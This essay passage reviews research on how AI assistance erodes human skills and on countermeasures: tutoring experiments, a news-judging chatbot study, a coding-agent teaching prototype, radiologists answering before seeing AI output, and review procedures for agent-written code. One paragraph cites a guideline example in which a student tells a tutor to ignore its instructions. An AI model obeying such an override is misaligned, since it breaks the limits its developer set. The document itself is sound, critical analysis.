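The guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment gave hints rather than answers and avoided the harm the plain chatbot caused. But in *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. In other research they cite, users found ways around the restriction. Maier and colleagues looked for a method that leaves all the help available.

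In the study, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. Between problems, some people saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. Others earned points for relying on the assistant less: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. A fourth group had both feedback and points.

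| Group | Problems on which people requested the answer | Test score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| With feedback | 13% | 67% |
| With points | 15% | 58% |
| With feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request an answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results were barely statistically significant in one-sided tests, and the confidence intervals reach or include no effect. People with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, compared with about 60% for people with an assistant but no feedback and 65% for people with no assistant. The feedback therefore seems to have prevented a small loss rather than taught people anything extra.

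The feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to request one answer right after another. After requesting an answer, people without feedback requested the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points made people use the assistant less in general, and people who could earn them reported more effort than people who got feedback.

The default may have mattered as much as the feedback. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever requested a full answer, whereas 61% of the participants Liu and colleagues asked said they had mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly was enough to put some people off. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is a guess, but changing the default would be easy to test.

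### A coach or a crutch for judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a widely reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also addresses whether an assistant should tell or ask. Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer, and people who had started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

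Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while people had the chatbot's help. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reported that the participants had become worse at detecting misinformation on their own, and that whether an AI acts "as a coach, versus as a crutch" depends on how it interacts with people.

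Neither conclusion is secure. The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom or fatigue could explain the drop. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. On those items the drop was 7 points, which could be due to chance. If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it at the start of a session as well as at the end. The results fit better with a temporary drop in effort after half an hour with a persuasive chatbot.

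Everyone used the same chatbot, so the evidence on coaches and crutches comes from comparing conversations afterwards. People whose conversations contained guiding questions did better alone on fake items (a correlation of 0.29). But 40 of the 48 cases the researchers analysed contained such questions, which leaves only eight for comparison. They also examined about 20 conversational moves, so one might well reach this level of significance by chance. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation. Some of that could be learning from earlier sessions, or people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations in which more questions came up.

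The idea that questions teach more than answers is still reasonable, and experiments with fractions and school mathematics give it some support. Danry told MIT News that it was "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". To test the idea on news, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, a chatbot that gives answers, or no chatbot.

### Coding agents that teach

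Asking questions before every answer would defeat the purpose of a coding agent, which programmers use so that they can get on with something else. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, July 2026) proposes teaching programmers alongside the work instead. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, observe that programmers used to learn a great deal by accident while searching for a solution, but an agent that finds the solution in seconds makes that search unnecessary.

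Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside the agent. In their example, a program notifies another system about a payment and retries after a fixed time if that fails. The agent changes the program to wait longer after each failure, say 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, plus a small random delay so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. SHIELD has the agent record what it changed, why, what else it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the programmer seems to know. If one looks new, it adds a question about it to a list the programmer can open at any time. A weak answer leads to a short lesson on that piece of code, and later to another question to check whether the lesson worked.

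The researchers set out six principles for such systems. Lessons should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's recorded reasoning, be unobtrusive, appear only when worthwhile, suit the programmer's level and end by checking what the programmer has learned. This approach is less intrusive than a box that blocks the screen. It also resembles how the two most successful AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked. They let the assistant write the code and then asked about it.

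So far, SHIELD is only a proposal with a working prototype. Mehra and colleagues report encouraging reactions to demonstrations inside their company and plan to study users later. Because opening the list is optional, people may ignore it, particularly before a deadline. The system is also initially set to treat every idea in a programmer's past code as understood, which may be wrong because people can struggle to follow their own old code.

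### What AI developers say about reliance

Some AI companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the right amount of help depends on the user's own aims, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with that. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the developer decides how much help is right by setting up a mathematics tutor to withhold answers. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints.

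Companies also offer learning modes that users can switch on. Maier and colleagues name ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which favour guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. Their sources for these modes are the companies' announcements, which describe what the modes are meant to do. They cite no measurements of what users can do after using them.

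The guided tutor in Turkey is the closest test, but it had the solutions in advance, and the students couldn't switch it off. Comparing students who choose a learning mode with students who don't would also be misleading, because those who choose it probably already want to learn. A fair trial would assign the mode at random and then give everyone an exam without AI. Guidelines are even harder to evaluate, because a company would have to show that its model follows them and that users benefit as a result.

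### Whose decision it is

Adults may reasonably object to software designed to make them think harder. If a tenant wants her deposit back and a chatbot responds with questions about housing law, it puts its designer's priorities before hers. She can also switch to another chatbot. A company that adds friction to its product may lose users to one that doesn't, and the first to leave could be those who most needed the friction.

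*Designing Against Deskilling* offers one reply, because its feedback showed people what they were doing while still letting them have any answer they asked for. Another is to let users choose in advance which abilities to protect. A trainee accountant might ask for hints on tax rules and full answers on spreadsheet formulas, and he would then be following his own plan. The tenant could leave everything switched off. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise asks for friction at critical decision points and respect for users' autonomy, which would rule out friction on every message.

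This answers the charge of paternalism better than the worry that users will turn the feature off. A trainee who chooses hints on Sunday may turn them off when he faces a deadline on Thursday. He may also not know what to protect, since the students in Turkey did not notice how little they had learned. And people who enjoy thinking are the most likely to choose a setting that asks more of it. A setting that takes a day to change would help with the deadline, but it would be maddening when he really needs the answer.

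The argument from choice also applies only to effort that people owe themselves. Priya can decide not to learn how overtime works. But if she approves a wrong payslip, a baker is underpaid, and he never agreed to let her skip the work. The bakery can fairly require her to compare the payslips with the time sheets, whatever she prefers, and it can't leave that check to program settings that she is free to change.

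## Work procedures that keep people competent and informed

If the bakery requires Priya to compare payslips with time sheets, it also has to decide in what order she does it. She could read the program's total and then see whether the time sheet supports it, or she could add up the hours herself before opening the program. An employer can set that order whatever software it uses. It can also schedule practice, test people without the software, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

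### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists who work for the company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

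| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the right answer is most certain there. Taken at face value, the results show that answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. But 19 people are too few to establish differences this small. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, since a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

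The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They kept about 95% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse their own decisions. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step did not seem to add time, but individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

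Whether the radiologists saw the AI's result before or after giving their own answer mattered least for the most urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate treatment, 67% of their answers agreed with it if they saw its result first, and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may already have been checking more carefully themselves when an animal's life was at stake. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs testing again.

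A first answer may be more useful to somebody other than the person who gave it. In many breast-screening programmes, two readers judge each mammogram separately and a third person settles disagreements. A hospital could treat the AI as one of the two readers and send disagreements to a colleague, instead of expecting the first doctor to overrule herself. That would take a lot of colleagues' time. In the veterinary study, a radiologist and the AI initially disagreed about four times per X-ray, so a hospital would have to refer only the disagreements that could change an animal's treatment. (The researchers had picked difficult images, and ordinary ones should produce fewer.)

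### Handing the task back for a while

If Priya added up every payslip by hand, the bakery would have little reason to use the program. Adaptive allocation is a compromise in which a task moves between person and machine as the work goes on. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested it in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system that handled the engine readings and sometimes failed.

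One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, people did so only if they had been missing too many of the automation's failures, and a control group never did. All three groups were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that used manual control detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed the task.

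Ten minutes of manual work out of 90 is not much, but the experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether people would need another turn every hour or every month. It is also unclear why the turn helped. People may have relearned what the readings normally look like, or remembered that the engine was their job too. If it helped only by breaking the monotony, a short rest might work as well.

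Giving the task back only to people who are monitoring badly spares the others extra work, but someone has to know who is monitoring badly. Researchers can tell because they planned the automation's failures, whereas Priya's manager has no list of the payslip errors she overlooked. A system could instead monitor people for signs of strain. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, repeatedly asked people in a simulated air traffic control task about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to see whether the answers predicted how well they would take over. When the automation had been doing less of the work, people were faster to separate aircraft that it had missed.

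It is much less certain that a brief return to manual work helps people who check a language model's output. Hilburn noted in a chapter on adaptive automation and mental workload that the early evidence came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. A person can take over monitoring engine readings at any moment, but ten minutes is too short to usefully take over a program that an agent has been writing for a month, because learning how it works could take days. A manager would have to hand back a small, complete task, such as reading one patient's X-ray or writing one part of a program.

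*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes a way for a machine that shares control with a person, for example in high-performance driving, to account for how its help affects the person's skill. The aim there is to help people learn to drive better, whereas the 1996 experiment was about noticing when the machine has failed. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes rotating responsibility between people and AI. It also argues that doing the work themselves at first can make it safer for people to delegate more later, because they learn to supervise the AI and find out which tasks it does well. People in a company that delegates everything from the start may never learn either.

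### How airlines schedule practice

Airlines combine practice on ordinary flights with regular simulator sessions. Under the standard American rules, a captain has a check or training in a simulator every six months, and every airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot who fails a check can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed.

Simulator sessions cover emergencies that would be too dangerous to practice with passengers on board. Since 2019, American rules have required pilots to practice flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading, a failure that nearly all the pilots in the Boeing 747 study handled badly.

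The rules leave more freedom over how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots chances to do this, especially when their workload is low. On long-haul flights workload is lowest in the cruise, but above 29,000 feet an autopilot normally has to hold the altitude because the vertical gaps between aircraft are so small. Pilots therefore practise mostly during the climb and descent, when they are busier, and airlines differ in how much they encourage hand flying.

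Flying has become very safe under this system. But aircraft, air traffic control and incident reporting all improved over the same period, so the safety record can't show how much the checks contributed. Practice also maintains only the skills it covers.

### Unaided practice and checks in hospitals and offices

Aviation has three advantages that many workplaces lack. Simulators let pilots make mistakes without hurting anyone. Licensing gives pilots a strong reason to be tested. And failures such as a stall or a missed altitude are obvious, so an examiner can spot them within minutes.

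A hospital may not find out for years that a doctor overlooked a growth, and even then a single case proves little. Suppose it wants to know whether one doctor's unaided detection rate has fallen from 28% to 22%, about the drop reported in Poland. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with the usual statistical test, it would need about 800 of her unaided examinations from before the suspected fall and 800 from after. If she does ten a month without AI, collecting the second set will take almost seven years.

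Standard test cases get round this problem in some specialties. If every doctor reads the same images and the examiners know the answers, a much shorter test is informative. Readers in Britain's breast-screening service already take such tests, in sets of 60 mammograms. This works less well for colonoscopy, because a recorded examination can test whether a doctor recognises a growth but not whether she would have steered the camera to the fold that hid it.

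Practising without AI on real patients can also mean missing growths. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 34% of patients with AI and 28% without. If she does 20 examinations a year without it to keep her skills up, she will miss growths in about one more patient a year. A pilot practising in a simulator puts no passengers at risk. The hospital could have the doctor inspect the bowel without the AI first, then switch it on for a second look before she finishes. She would get her practice and the patient would still benefit from the AI, but the examination would take longer.

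Several publications recommend regular checks without AI. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, in *The Deskilling Effect*, call for hospitals to monitor competence with the AI off and to design work so that it preserves skills. Sánchez suggests that departments using AI to interpret images or guide procedures regularly audit their doctors' unaided performance. He calls this a research question rather than a ready standard, because nobody knows how often to test, how small a decline the tests could detect or how much changes in the mix of patients would distort the results. He also suggests a trial that would randomly assign training hospitals to different policies on early access to AI, then test junior doctors' reasoning without it.

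A bad result on an unaided test can have several causes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that people who check less may still be able to find errors but have lost the incentive, or they may be tired, have harder cases or think that somebody else is responsible. It recommends repeated tests under standard conditions that give people a good reason to try. If a radiologist catches every error on such a test but few at work on Friday afternoons, her employer should look at her workload before sending her for more training.

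Offices have fewer standards for judging skill. Writing a letter to a landlord requires no license, and two good letters may have little in common. A law firm could still ask its juniors to draft one letter a month without AI and have a partner mark it. This would mainly require an hour of the partner's time, and the marking is what teaches the junior. Without it, the exercise would show whether juniors can still produce a letter, but not whether the letter is any good.

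### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists recently had to invent a check of this sort for one of their leading conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or knowing why anyone studies them. The organisers worried that they would be flooded with papers and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions.

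The organizers of STOC 2027 decided to allow AI and test authors' understanding. The conference's *Call for Papers* permits authors to use language models but requires them to disclose any substantive use. All authors must be human, and each can be named on at most five papers, which the conference posts publicly. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but at least one author must appear on screen and give the talk.

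A good video is evidence that one named person can talk sensibly about the paper for 20 minutes. Somebody who pasted a problem into a chatbot and submitted the result unread would find this hard. But because the video is recorded, an author can rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt to ask what happens without one of the assumptions. The other authors may not understand the paper at all. The video also can't show that the proof is correct, so reviewers have to judge that from the paper.

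Reviewers may skip the video, and they may also reject a paper purely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. That could punish someone who understands the work well but speaks badly on camera or in English.

Taking the rule seriously requires a lot of time. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Watching one video for each would take 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Authors need time too. Huiberts, a researcher who enjoys making such videos, writes in *The STOC Video* (2026) that she spends about half a week on one. Hers are polished and public, whereas STOC will accept a plain recording of a video call. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and perhaps many more without new rules, so it is unclear from the total whether the rules put anyone off.

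A live conversation would be harder to fake. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses a statement in which theory faculty ask hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. An examiner can follow up a vague answer, which also helps someone who knows the subject but explained it badly the first time. A department can do this for the few people it might hire. STOC could hardly do it for 1,665 papers in a few weeks, but it could question a random sample of authors, or those whose papers it is about to accept.

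Disclosure is easier to administer, but the disclosures are harder to use. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that admitting to AI use will not count against a paper. Authors then have no reason to lie, but he asks what anyone should do with the information. Fortnow says that once departments use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. Feige (2026) still thinks conferences should ask how far AI contributed, as part of a wider change in their policies. STOC describes its own rules as experiments, and disclosures could also help it evaluate them by showing whether papers with more AI involvement came with worse talks.

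### A worked example: reviewing code that an agent wrote

Suppose four programmers maintain the payroll program that Priya's bakery uses. An AI agent writes 40 changes a week. Reviewing each one takes the team half an hour, or 20 hours a week in total. Most changes are minor, such as a new colour for a button, but about eight affect pay or personal data. The programmers could apply extra checks to those eight and to two others drawn at random, in case they have misjudged which changes are risky.

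The reviewer would make an independent first judgement before opening the agent's code. She would read the request and spend ten minutes writing down what the change should do, what might go wrong and one test that would reveal it. For a change to overtime, she might test a shift that runs past midnight into a public holiday. If she read the agent's code and tests first, she might check only the cases the agent had covered. She can also run her test, so she is less likely than the radiologists to dismiss a result that contradicts her.

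An explanation duty would require the programmer who asked for a change to spend ten minutes telling a colleague what it does and why, without the agent's help. This would happen after the review and before the change goes live. The colleague would pick a line and ask what would happen without it. The programmer should answer in person, because contributors to open-source projects have sent mentors AI-written answers to such questions. The duty would also stop him from leaving all the work of understanding the change to the reviewer.

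The unassisted test would take place every three months and be unrelated to that week's changes. Each programmer would spend three hours without AI, finding faults that a colleague has planted in a copy of the program and repairing one of them. Including four hours of preparation, the test would take 16 hours of staff time a quarter.

| Procedure | Cost per week, 10 changes | Cost per week, all 40 |
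|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement (10 min) | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Explanation (10 min for two people) | 3 h 20 min | 13 h 20 min |
| Unassisted test | about 1 h 15 min | about 1 h 15 min |
| Total | about 6 h 15 min | about 21 h 15 min |

Checking ten changes this way adds less than a third to the team's review time, while checking every change would more than double it. If a serious payroll mistake takes 40 hours to fix, the procedures would save as much time as they take by preventing one about every six weeks. A team whose mistakes are rarer or quicker to fix than that should do less, unless it also values being able to explain a payslip or keep working during an outage.

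The procedures protect against different losses. A first judgement takes little time and produces a test that the team can run again after every later change. An explanation helps a colleague who has never seen that part of the program, which a first judgement doesn't do. The unassisted test won't catch errors in this week's payslips, but it may reveal that only the most senior programmer can find a fault in the overtime rules, which the team would want to know before she leaves. A team that had time for only one procedure might start with first judgements on the eight risky changes, which would take 80 minutes a week.

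### When procedures become box-ticking

Under time pressure, people tend to keep the part of a procedure that leaves a record and drop the part that takes thought. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart had become a record kept without that thought. In the payroll team, the reviewer could write "check holidays" in five seconds, and the form would look as complete as if she had thought about it for ten minutes. Sánchez likewise objects that a doctor can satisfy laws requiring human oversight of medical AI by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

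Asking for reasons makes this a little harder. Sánchez cites the ethics writer Sokol, who recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, giving a reason other than that the AI said so. But a busy doctor can paste in a stock reason or ask the AI to write one. How doctors justify these decisions is becoming a practical question, because NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

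Managers can count how often people overrule the machine, but Sánchez warns against using this count alone, since a rate near zero could mean either that doctors accept everything or that the AI is nearly always right. If an AI is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would overrule it twice and a careless one not at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If managers set a target for the rate, reviewers can also meet it by rejecting good advice.

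Planted errors reveal more because somebody knows the right answer. At airports, for example, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and the screeners learn afterwards which ones were fictitious. In the payroll team, one programmer could slip a fault into a change every two weeks, note where it is and remove it if the reviewer misses it. Each of the four would face about six planted faults a year, which is enough to notice somebody who finds none but too few to rank the others. However, a fault that its author forgets to remove could reach a customer.

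These procedures don't help if people have no time to do the checks. People will also learn to evade a rule that demands an independent judgement first even when that makes the work worse, as in the ten-minute essays. The payroll team could write an exception into its rule, so that when a customer needs a repair by five o'clock, the programmer may put off the explanation until the following week and the team keeps a list of outstanding explanations. If the list gets longer every month, the manager has to let the team make fewer changes or openly drop the requirement.
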